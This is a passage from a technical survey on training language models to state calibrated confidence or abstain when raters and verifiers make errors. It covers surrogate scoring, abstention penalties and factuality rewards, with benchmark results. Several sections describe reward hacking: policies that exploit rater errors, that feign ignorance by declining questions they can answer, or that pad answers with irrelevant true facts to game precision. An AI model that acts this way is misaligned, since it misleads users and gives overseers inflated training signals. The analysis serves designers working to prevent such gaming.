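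Records from training can't replace fresh labels either. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study a fixed verifier that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. They prove that the complete record of prompts, answers and verdicts looks the same whether or not any accepted answers are wrong, so no monitor that relies on this record alone can detect the errors. Liu and Chen avoid this limit only by assuming that several raters err independently. The errors can also reinforce themselves, because as wrong answers make up more of the accepted answers, they contribute more to each training update. Reward can then rise while correctness falls. This happened in Moya, Thornley and Lin's language-model experiment, and a correction based on true labels for some of the accepted answers reversed it. A designer who already has experts audit the policy's answers during training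 can use their verdicts to re-estimate a and b.

### Corrected labels in language-model training

El Mansouri and colleagues ran the most direct test of this kind of correction in training a language model. They trained small models on school mathematics, rewarding only correctness as judged by existing reward models. To estimate a and b, they set aside about 1,500 problems and changed numbers in half of the answers to make them wrong. One reward model almost never accepted a wrong answer (a = 0.02) but rejected 39% of right ones. With that judge, the correction raised a one-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming problems, a different reward model accepted 53% of wrong answers, and the correction added 1.5 points for one policy and 0.1 for another.

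These gains are weaker evidence than they look. When the reward is only a verdict, the correction subtracts a and divides by 1 − a − b. The training algorithm in these runs then subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels the subtraction of a, so the correction only enlarges the differences between rewards. Weakening the penalty for drifting from the reference model would have much the same effect.

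Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the second step too. El Mansouri and colleagues point out that the simple correction should then have no effect. Yet in one pair of runs, accuracy was 76.5% without it and 72.8% with it. They interpret the drop as a sign that the divisor also needs correcting, and accuracy reached 79.1% when they corrected both. But if the first two runs should have been equivalent, the difference of nearly four points between them suggests that chance accounts for a good part of such results.

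They also used artificial noise to test how much a correction can recover. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, a small Qwen model reached 48.4% without the correction, 56.3% with it and 74.3% with perfect labels.

None of these experiments scored stated confidence. The correction could matter more when confidence is scored, because it would change which stated probability scores best as well as rescaling the reward. Errors in a and b would also matter more. A slightly wrong multiplier does little harm to a policy that only has to be right, but it would teach a policy that states probabilities to state the wrong ones.

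### Asking the rater for a probability

The second route replaces the verdict with the rater's own probability, r, and scores the answer −(c − r)². As with the instruction that asked raters for a probability, the policy does best by stating the average rating. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) call this proxy scoring in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*. They prove that the squared version is strictly proper exactly when the proxy is unbiased, meaning its average equals the true probability.

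Ratings are unbiased only if they average 95% for answers that the policy is rightly 95% sure of, 30% for answers it is rightly 30% sure of, and so on. Even perfectly calibrated raters can fail this condition. The earlier raters, who knew the truth for 40% of answers and wrote 50% for the rest, would be perfectly calibrated if they wrote 65%, the policy's overall accuracy, for the rest. But their ratings would then average 0.4p + 0.39 for answers with probability p of being correct, so the policy would still learn to say 77% when it is 95% sure and 51% when it is 30% sure.

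A designer who knew those figures could undo the shrinkage by scoring against (r − 0.39)/0.4 instead of r. Surrogate scoring corrects verdicts in the same way, and Liu, Wang and Chen describe their rules as one class of proxy scoring. So a designer who asks for a probability still needs to know how the rater errs, unless the errors average out.

They might do so when raters see the same evidence as the policy, such as a contract or a set of test results, and differ only in how they weigh it. They are unlikely to when the policy knows more than the raters. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) suggests that scoring people against the average of everyone's estimates may encourage honesty if each person thinks that average is better than their own belief, but a policy that knows more than its raters has no reason to think so.

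Labelled examples can improve the proxy. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, used half of each of four benchmarks to learn how to convert the votes of many AI judges into probabilities, with an option to adjust them by topic. Keeping the weak judges helped, because their disagreements marked uncertain cases and the method could correct for stable biases. On RewardBench 2, the full panel of 174 reward models had a logarithmic loss of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the best five. A loss of 0.006 amounts to giving the right verdict a probability of about 99.4%, which is nearly as good as having the correct labels, so the result is little evidence about judges who mostly can't tell whether an answer is correct. Because the method aims at calibration, its probabilities could also still shrink the policy's reports in the way just described.

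### Tests on human forecasts

Forecasters have faced the same problem for longer. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a project for DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which people predicted whether thousands of social science findings would replicate. Other teams planned to retest only about 250 of them, so the project used surrogate scoring as one way to reward forecasts that nobody would check.

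Witkowski and colleagues tested proxy scoring on geopolitical forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. Their proxy was the average forecast on each question, moved somewhat towards 0 or 1. They compared 210 pairs of forecasters, using 30 questions at a time to judge which of the two was better. They estimated that proxy scores picked the better forecaster 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scores based on real outcomes. With four questions or fewer, proxy scores did slightly better than outcome-based scores, probably because one surprising outcome can greatly change an outcome-based score but hardly moves the average forecast.

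*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) used surrogate scores, proxy scores and three related methods to find good forecasters in 14 datasets before any outcome was known. Combining only the top-ranked people's forecasts was more accurate overall than four existing ways of combining everyone's forecasts. The results did not differ significantly between the five scoring methods.

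These two studies scored forecasts that people had already made, so they show that the scores can identify good forecasters, but not whether people would stay honest if the scores determined their pay. Witkowski and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy built from other people's forecasts will be slightly biased in practice, but think forecasters are unlikely to know the bias well enough to exploit it. This reassurance doesn't extend to training a language model, where exploiting the bias requires no prior knowledge of it. Over many thousands of scored answers, training will move the model's stated confidence towards whatever number the raters give on average.

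## Paying the model to abstain

A designer who doesn't need a probability can ask the policy for something simpler, which is to answer or say "I don't know". The usual score gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer, where L is the penalty for an error. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − L(1 − p) on average. That is better than abstaining when

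p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the abstention threshold, t, which goes back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. It is 50% for L = 1, 75% for L = 3 and 90% for L = 9. In the running example, "1887" is 65% likely to be right, so at L = 1 it scores 0.30 on average and the policy should answer. At L = 3 it scores −0.40 on average and the policy should abstain. Giving 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

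A reader learns less from an abstention than from a hedge. From a policy trained at L = 3, "I don't know" means only that its best answer is less than 75% likely to be right. A local historian who would gladly start from an answer that is 65% likely to be right doesn't get one. The penalty also doesn't discourage vagueness. At L = 3, "some time in the late nineteenth century" still scores 0.80 if it counts as correct under the label, so the policy will give that answer instead of abstaining.

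### Why most tests reward guessing

Accuracy, the most common measure of a language model, sets L to zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that any guess with some chance of being right then has a higher expected score than abstaining. They reviewed ten popular tests and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and its scale may still rate "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors. Developers choose models and training methods partly by such scores, so the tests favour models that guess.

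On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and didn't answer the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but at L = 1 it scores −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5. When the questions came with a note that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered nearly all of them and got 21.8% right. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so it had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong.

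Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. They tested this on four models, with and without a simple check against errors. In the check, the model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Each cell below gives the average score without the check, then with it.

| Model | L = 0, not stated | L = 1, not stated | L = 0, stated | L = 1, stated |
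|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy, in the first column, would reject the check for all four models. When the models are told the score, the check helps everywhere. The third column is weaker evidence than it looks, because at L = 0 the check picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. The second column shows that counting errors is enough to make the check worthwhile, whether or not the model is told the score. Telling the models the score also helps on its own, because they adjust to it. Without the check, it raised Grok 4's score at L = 1 from 0.02 to 0.22.

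They didn't adjust enough. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by always abstaining. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) reports an even smaller response from 11 leading models that were told about penalties of up to 100 points per error. On questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% wrong. The models and subjects differed from those in the SimpleQA tests, which may explain the smaller response.

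Current models differ widely in how often they are wrong. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports a net score equivalent to L = 1, multiplied by 100. At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Together with its net score, this implies that it was wrong on about 22% of questions and gave no full answer to only about 10%. Similar arithmetic puts Carbon at about 59% right and 5% wrong. At L = 3, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2.

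The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among responses that weren't fully right. It was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Carbon and, by the arithmetic above, roughly 70% for Fable 5.1. A low rate doesn't by itself show good judgement, since a model that declined every question would score 0%.

### Abstaining under a fallible rater

These tests have answer keys. In training without one, the policy compares t with the chance that the rater accepts its answer, which in the running example is 0.5 + 0.4p. It therefore answers when

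p > (t − a) / (1 − a − b)

At L = 3, the designer wants the policy to abstain when its answer is less than 75% likely to be correct, but the policy learns to abstain only below 62.5%. For example, the answer "1887" is 65% likely to be correct, but the rater accepts it 76% of the time. It therefore earns an average of 0.76 − 3 × 0.24 = +0.04, so the policy answers. The same answer would average 0.65 − 3 × 0.35 = −0.40 if it were scored against the truth.

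| L | Threshold the designer wants | Threshold the policy learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 67% | 42% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 80% | 75% |
| 5 | 83% | 83% |
| 9 | 90% | 100% |

With this rater, a penalty of 1 never makes abstaining better than answering, because even an answer that is certainly wrong passes half the time and so scores the same on average as abstaining. A penalty above 9 makes abstaining best even when the policy is certain its answer is right, because the rater rejects a tenth of right answers. The rule can only work if *t* lies between *a* and 1 − *b*.

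A designer who knows *a* and *b* can get the intended 75% by setting L to 4. The previous section's correction for wrong labels has the same effect. It changes the L = 3 score to 2 points for acceptance and −8 for rejection, which is twice the L = 4 score.

The learned threshold is very sensitive to *a*. If training raises *a* from 0.5 to 0.7, the threshold falls from 62.5% to 25% at L = 3, and from 75% to 50% at L = 4. If *a* reaches 0.75, a policy trained at L = 3 never abstains. The penalty also strengthens the incentive to raise *a*. Getting a wrong answer accepted instead of rejected gains the policy 1 point when there is no penalty, but 4 points at L = 3, because it earns one point instead of losing three.

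### Feigned ignorance

The opposite failure is a policy that says "I don't know" when it does know. Suppose raters reject 30% of right answers on a specialised topic. At L = 3, a policy certain of its answer scores 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2 on average, so it does better by saying "I don't know".

With the usual rater, an answer that the policy is certain of scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 at L = 3. If a bonus for modesty raises the score for "I don't know" above 0.6, the policy does best by giving that response to every question. The rater can't detect this from the response, because "I don't know" looks the same whether or not the policy could have answered.

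In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the reward at 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. They trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. The threshold column follows from the rewards.

| Payment for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: abstained | Granite: right | Qwen: abstained | Qwen: right |
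|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 46.4% | 6.5% | 60.0% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 15.0% | 16% | 55.7% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 0% | 41% | 48.0% |

Abstaining on every question may have been Granite's best available strategy, even though it looks like pretence. The untrained model was right 46.8% of the time when it had to answer, which is below thresholds of 50% and 65%. At either threshold, abstaining on everything was therefore correct if Granite couldn't distinguish the questions it would get right from the others. Qwen could do this to some extent. At a payment of 0.3, it gave about 20 percentage points fewer right answers and about 22 points fewer wrong ones than its untrained version. This implies that it would have got nearly half of the declined questions right, a high share for questions it answered with "I don't know".

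Their results on open-ended mathematics are harder to excuse. After reinforcement learning alone, with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, Granite got 66% of problems right and never abstained. In another run, they first fine-tuned the model to say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong, then set the reward for abstaining to 0. It abstained on 96.1% of problems and got 1.9% right. A model that can learn to get 66% right should answer far more often at a threshold of 50%.

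How often the model abstained before reinforcement learning seems to have determined both outcomes. The original model said "I don't know" to only 0.03% of the mathematics problems, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward. After fine-tuning, the model said it about 60% of the time, and Jha and colleagues believe it couldn't recover from abstaining so often. Their test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences in their results mean little.

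### Results with answer keys

The rule has worked well in several experiments with reliable labels. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used L = 1 and trained models of seven and eight billion parameters with GRPO. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents, averaged over four sets of factual questions.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 1, per 100 questions |
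|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | −16.4 |
| Reward for correctness only | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 4.5 |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 25.6 |

TruthRL's rate of right answers was 8 percentage points lower than that of training for correctness alone, and its rate of wrong answers was 29 points lower. On CRAG, one of the four test sets, TruthRL training reduced wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised right answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. Training for correctness alone raised right answers to 60.3%.

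Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each of several values of the penalty L, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. On competition mathematics, raising L from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers by a four-billion-parameter Qwen model from 11.4% to 2.75%, while abstention rose from almost nothing to 34%. More than half of that reduction in errors was already present at L = 1, where the model was wrong 6.25% of the time and right 87.6% of the time, only one point less than with no penalty. Raising L from 1 to 10 lost about seven right answers for every error avoided. That is worthwhile if an error really is ten times as bad as a right answer is good, but may not be if errors are less serious.

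They also tried training one model for all penalties by stating L in the prompt. Abstention rose with L, but by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 for the separate models. Wu and colleagues had the same problem when they put a threshold in the prompt. For now, a designer who needs several thresholds may have to train a separate model for each.

Those models can be combined by passing a question on whenever one abstains. Mohamadi and colleagues asked the most cautious model first and moved to a less cautious one after each abstention. When they stopped before the model with no penalty, 88.5% of problems were answered correctly and 6.9% incorrectly, with an average of 1.5 queries per problem. A human expert could answer the questions that remain.

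### Paying according to what the policy can do

A fixed reward for abstaining is the same whether or not the policy could have answered. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that this can ruin training early on. They applied the L = 1 score to a set of factual questions on which the models often failed. GRPO compares a group of responses to the same question. Among groups that mixed abstentions with other responses, the most common kind contained only abstentions and wrong answers. Abstaining always scores above average in such a group, so the policy learned to abstain before it had learned which questions it could answer. In their runs with 64 questions per training step, abstention quickly reached 100%, and learning stopped because every response got the same reward.

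KARL, their alternative, rewards abstention only if none of the responses sampled for that question is right. Otherwise, it penalizes abstention as much as an error. At the start of training, KARL rewards only correctness on half of the questions, so that the policy first improves its answers. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
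|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Reward for correctness only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Fixed payments, L = 1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

At L = 1, KARL scores 26.0 per 100 questions and the fixed payments score 23.4. With a Qwen model the order reverses, with KARL at 2.1 and the fixed payments at 6.8. KARL reliably gives more answers, but whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful an error is.

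One right answer in a group is also weak evidence that the policy knows the answer. If a policy has a 30% chance of getting a question right, eight independent attempts will include at least one right answer 94% of the time, and KARL will then penalize abstention as severely as an error. A fallible rater makes this much worse. If the rater independently accepts each wrong answer half the time, eight wrong attempts will include at least one accepted answer 99.6% of the time, so KARL would hardly ever reward abstaining, even on questions the policy cannot answer at all.

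*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the group to estimate p, the share of attempts that are right, and derives a reward of 1 − 2p for abstaining. Answering earns 2p − 1 on average at L = 1, so the threshold stays at 50%, but the gap between answering and abstaining is twice what it would be if abstaining earned 0. For "1887", answering earns 0.3 on average and abstaining earns −0.3. Adding this term directly to the reward slightly reduced accuracy, because it shifted the group average that GRPO subtracts from every response's reward. *TIAR* therefore adds it after that subtraction, and only to abstentions.

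TIAR's gains were small. It beat the fixed rewards on 17 of 31 datasets by Pan and colleagues' main measure, which is close to what chance would produce, and they trained each model only once. TIAR also needs accurate labels, as they acknowledge. Their labels came from a small language model, and a judge of this kind had matched human verdicts 82.3% of the time in an earlier evaluation. With the running example's rater, the measured success rate is at least 50% even when every answer is wrong, so the reward for abstaining is never positive.

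### Drifting into silence

Training can teach a policy to abstain on questions it usually gets right, even when every label is correct. In the bridge example, half the questions are about famous bridges and half are about obscure ones. The policy answers 90% of the first group correctly and 40% of the second. At L = 3, answering scores an average of 0.6 on famous bridges and −1.4 on obscure ones. The best policy answers only the questions about famous bridges and averages 0.3 over all questions. Answering every question averages −0.4, which is worse than the 0 for answering none.

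*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how the reward can rise from −0.4 to 0 during training and get stuck there. Each update changes weights that affect many questions. The losses on obscure bridges are larger than the gains on famous ones, so the first updates make the model less likely to answer questions about either.

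The size of an update is proportional to s(1 − s), where s is the chance that the policy answers. This factor is 0.25 at s = 50%, about 0.01 at s = 1% and about 0.0001 at s = 0.01%. Once the policy has almost stopped answering, it rarely produces an answer that could earn a reward, so it has little opportunity to learn that answering questions about famous bridges is rewarded. The penalty for drifting from the reference model should pull the policy back, but that pull contains the same factor and also fades. Meanwhile, the average reward keeps rising towards zero, which looks like progress on a training chart.

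They tested this on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, using a mix of easy and hard factual questions chosen so that answering everything would lose points. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer, the median chance that it would answer fell from 100% to under 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer those questions, it was still right 94–97% of the time. This is the clearest case in these studies of a model abstaining on questions it can answer. In a control run, they removed the reward from the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones.

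A single run with a seven-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. The model answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps and then recovered, though not on every question.

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which pushes stated confidence towards 0% or 100%, also shifts the threshold for answering. Suppose a group contains seven abstentions and one answer, which earns a reward of r. The answer's distance from the group average is 7r/8, and the standard deviation is √7|r|/8. Their ratio is +2.65 for a right answer and −2.65 for a wrong one, whatever the size of L. GRPO therefore penalises an error exactly as much as it rewards a right answer, which moves the threshold to 50%.

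At L = 3, this pushes a policy that rarely answers towards answering "1887", although the designer wants it to abstain. When answers are more common, the full penalty applies again and pushes the policy back towards abstaining. Che and colleagues show that on such questions the policy settles at an answer rate on the order of one divided by the group size. The push towards answering is stronger with the fallible rater, because every answer has at least a 50% chance of passing. Leaving out the division restores the intended penalty, but it doesn't keep the policy from drifting towards always abstaining. The full-model runs left it out and still collapsed.

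To reconcile this with the successes of TruthRL and TIAR, Che and colleagues point out that both used L = 1, where the designer intended a threshold of 50%. They also suggest that answering everything may not have lost points on the training questions. That is plausible for Llama with retrieved documents, which was right more often than wrong on CRAG even before training. It is less plausible for Qwen without documents. After training for correctness alone, Qwen got 35.3% of the CRAG questions right and 64.5% wrong, so answering everything lost points. Yet with TruthRL, the model answered about a third of the questions and got three-quarters of those right.

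Reinforced Hesitation gave mixed results. On logic puzzles at L = 10, abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80 and fell back to 10% by step 300. At L = 20, the model stopped answering. On mathematics at L = 10, answering everything would have lost points, but the model still answered about two-thirds of the problems. The models in Reinforced Hesitation could reason about a problem before deciding whether to answer, whereas Che and colleagues' models had to choose with their first word. Reasoning may let the decision depend more on the question. Che and colleagues' proof doesn't fully cover ordinary language models, so the collapse is best treated as a real risk whose likelihood nobody can yet predict.

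The average reward won't show whether the model is declining questions it could answer. To check, a designer should regularly force it to answer a sample of the questions it declines, using ones with known answers. If it gets most of them right, it is abstaining for some reason other than not knowing the answers.

### Deciding after training

Che and colleagues fix this by no longer training the policy to abstain. As in RLCR, the policy answers every question and reports its confidence. After training, the developer withholds answers whose confidence is below the threshold. The researchers recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier score, whereas RLCR weights them equally. With this fix, the small model's share of questions answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The larger model answered 98% of questions, with 94% accuracy. A small added component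 read the confidence from the model's internal activations, so these runs don't show that confidence stated in words would work as well.

In Mohamadi and colleagues' comparison on mathematics, however, Reinforced Hesitation matched a model trained much like RLCR when errors carried no penalty, and scored higher when they did. Training a policy to abstain can therefore work better than applying a threshold afterwards, provided the policy doesn't collapse.

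The component that estimates confidence can also run while the model is still working, which saves computing time when the model stops early. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on a model's internal activations to predict how likely its final answer was to be right, and stopped the model when that probability fell below the reward for abstaining. On olympiad mathematics, Phi-3 normally got 16% of problems right. When it abstained on 90% of them, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the other methods they tried.

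With a fallible rater, all these estimates would predict acceptance instead of truth. But the developer could correct the threshold without retraining, whereas a policy that has learned to abstain at the wrong point has to be retrained. For the rater in the running example, withholding answers with less than an 80% chance of acceptance gives the intended threshold of 75%. If an audit later shows that *a* was really 0.6 during training, the developer can raise the cut-off to 82.5%.

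## Replacing the rater's verdict with a verifier's

A designer who can't correct for the rater's errors may be able to reduce them by having a person or a program look up the answer. In the running example, reducing the errors means widening the gap 1 − a − b beyond 0.4.

### Giving raters the evidence

Early systems kept the human rater and made the policy supply the evidence. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web and collect quotations, so that raters could check an answer against passages instead of doing their own research. People preferred its answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time. DeepMind's GopherCite, which Menick, Trebacz and colleagues described in 2022, attached a word-for-word quotation to each answer. Raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. They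 approved 80% of its answers to real search queries, and 90% when the model declined to answer the third of questions it was least sure about.

A quotation proves only that someone wrote the quoted words, so a false answer can come with a genuine quotation. Menick and colleagues acknowledged this after testing GopherCite on questions about common misconceptions. Automatic verifiers run their own search, which at least stops the policy from quoting selectively.

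### From an answer to a score

Much of the recent work uses a verifier called VeriScore, which Song, Kim and Iyyer designed to measure how factual long answers are (*VERISCORE*, 2024). Suppose the answer is "The bridge probably opened in 1887. It has five arches and carries a single track."

1. A language model splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own, so "it" becomes the name of the bridge. Opinions, advice and hypotheticals are not claims.
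2. A program sends each claim to Google and keeps the titles and snippets of up to ten results.
3. Another model compares the claim with the results and marks it supported, contradicted or inconclusive. "Inconclusive" nearly always means that no result mentions some part of the claim.
4. A formula combines the marks. The simplest one is precision, the share of claims with support. If the search confirms the arches and the track but finds nothing about the date, precision is two-thirds.

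VeriScore's full formula also credits an answer for having as many supported claims as is typical for its subject.

Search rarely shows that a claim is false. When people applied the three marks to 320 claims, they found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and 42.2% inconclusive. Song and colleagues then merged the last two groups into "unsupported", so most of the claims that VeriScore counts against an answer are inconclusive. Searching harder didn't help much. When the researchers read the full web pages for 15 inconclusive claims and looked for more evidence, they confirmed one and found weak evidence against another. Two were too vague to check, and the other 11 stayed inconclusive.

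### Is "probably 1887" the same claim as "1887"?

A verifier can ignore the hedge and check the plain claim. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, did this in the claim-splitting step they used for evaluation and for one of their baseline rewards. They told the model to turn phrases such as "may be" into the underlying factual claim, as long as it was documented somewhere. "Probably 1887" then scores the same as "1887", however confident the policy is, so training will eliminate hedging if any other part of the reward slightly favours an assured tone.

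Another option is for the verifier to skip hedged claims as speculation, so that a claim with "probably" in it isn't counted. If the score is precision, an extra counted claim raises the expected score only when its chance of being supported is higher than the precision of the rest of the answer. If eight of the ten other claims are supported, the policy should hedge any claim with less than an 80% chance of support. If only four are supported, it should hedge only claims below 40%. The policy would therefore hedge the same date in a good answer but not in a poor one. It could also add any number of hedged guesses with a 5% chance of being right without lowering the score.

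If the hedge stays in the claim, the verifier has to determine what would contradict it. A page that gives 1891 as the opening year contradicts "the bridge opened in 1887", but a lenient verifier would find no contradiction with "the bridge may have opened in 1887", and the policy would learn to put "may" in every sentence. The verifier in *EAVer* (2026) copies claims word for word and can label them only as supported or unsupported.

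Some qualifiers do belong in the claim because they change its meaning. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a claim splitter that earns part of its reward for keeping details such as time, attribution, conditions and scope. "Probably" describes the policy's belief rather than the bridge, so no web page can confirm it.

Separating the claim from the confidence is cleaner. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), the policy writes each claim with its own probability. After a calibration training stage, each claim scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, minus a small fixed penalty ε, so including a claim raises the expected score when its chance of being correct is above ε. The researchers apply this reward only to the words of the claim, which keeps it from distorting the stated probability. A designer could also give each probability a Brier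 score against the verifier's mark, which would reward honesty about every claim the verifier can settle.

### What "not found" should count as

Suppose a search correctly settles 40% of claims about obscure bridges and finds nothing about the other 60%. Suppose also that it is as likely to settle a true claim as a false one. The table shows the confidence a policy learns to state under the Brier score, depending on how the designer marks the unsettled claims.

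| "Not found" counts as | Policy is 95% sure | Policy is 65% sure | Policy is 30% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (0) | 38% | 26% | 12% |
| Half right (0.5) | 68% | 56% | 42% |
| Right (1) | 98% | 86% | 72% |
| Missing (no score) | 95% | 65% | 30% |

Counting "not found" as wrong gives a = 0 and b = 0.6. Counting it as right gives a = 0.6 and b = 0. The gap is 0.4 either way, because the choice only changes which kind of error the verifier makes and adds no information about the bridge.

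Each choice also affects what the policy writes about. If "not found" counts as wrong, the policy can score better by guessing about a famous subject than by stating an obscure truth. Suppose the search settles 90% of claims about famous bridges and 40% of claims about obscure ones. A claim about a famous bridge with an even chance of being right then passes 45% of the time, while a claim about an obscure bridge that the policy knows for certain passes 40% of the time. If "not found" counts as right, the policy gains by inventing details that no web page mentions. Leaving these claims unscored lets invented details escape the score, which is the same weakness as the rater's "cannot tell" option, even though it looks ideal in the table. A designer could correct for known error rates, but would need separate rates for each topic, since they depend on how much people have written about it.

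Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tested how much the source of evidence matters by checking claims from model-written biographies against web search, and then against each person's Wikipedia article. Wikipedia supported only about two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Precision fell by about 20 points for models that gave long answers, and the ranking of the models changed.

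They also had two people check 300 of VeriScore's marks. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. These figures can be roughly converted to *a* and *b*, which are the shares of wrong claims accepted and right claims rejected. VeriScore accepted 12.0 of the 27.6 claims in the untrained model's average biography. At that rate, *a* would be about 0.03 and *b* about 0.32, so the gap would be 0.65. VeriScore would then be a large improvement on the running example's rater and would accept almost no wrong claims. But the two people were judging whether the search results supported a claim, so they repeated any error in the web page and counted a true claim as unsupported if nobody had documented it.

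### Rewarding precision

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, made VeriScore fast enough to use during training, cutting the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds. They paid the policy

F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

where F is the number of supported claims and T the number of all claims. W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the answer to the untrained model's.

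| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

With precision as the only reward, the answers became more accurate and more detailed, but GPT-4o judged them worse. The policy had learned to score well with accurate facts that didn't address the question. Asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version replied that he was an immigration attorney, then gave a long and accurate account of immigration law. Adding a reward for detail made this problem worse.

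The main model was rewarded for precision and relevance, with no separate reward for detail. Compared with the untrained model, its precision was 23.1 points higher, it made 23% more supported claims, and its win rate was 54.4%. Training could still make answers more detailed because F / (T + 1) rises with the number of claims when precision stays the same.

The relevance term is small, though. An answer with two supported claims out of four scores 0.4 on the precision term. Adding ten true but general statements raises this to 12/15, or 0.8. Losing the relevance bonus lowers the score by at most 0.1.

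Amatya and colleagues found answers that sound humble but still earn this kind of reward. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, their policy wrote that it wasn't sure it had any information about him, then explained what garden designers do. The precision term gave this answer 0.93 out of 1. The admission alone would have earned nothing. These answers came from a run without the relevance term, but adding the term made no measurable difference.

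The same team could not reproduce the gains in precision and detail. Precision rose by only 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general questions, and the number of supported claims fell. They trained for 11% as many steps and updated only a small set of added weights, so their result is weak evidence about the full method. Training may not cause the padding, since every method that produced long answers padded about two-fifths of them.

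The results on short questions are more worrying. On SimpleQA, the untrained model declined 81% of questions and got 15% wrong. After training for long-form factuality, it declined 41% and got 53% wrong. Nearly all of this change came from the supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, so the reward probably didn't cause it. But a designer who measured only the precision of long answers would have missed it.

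*Baichuan-M3* (2026), the report on a medical model, describes a different defence against this kind of gaming. The size of the factuality penalty depends on how well the answer does the medical task.

### Rewarding answers with no contradictions

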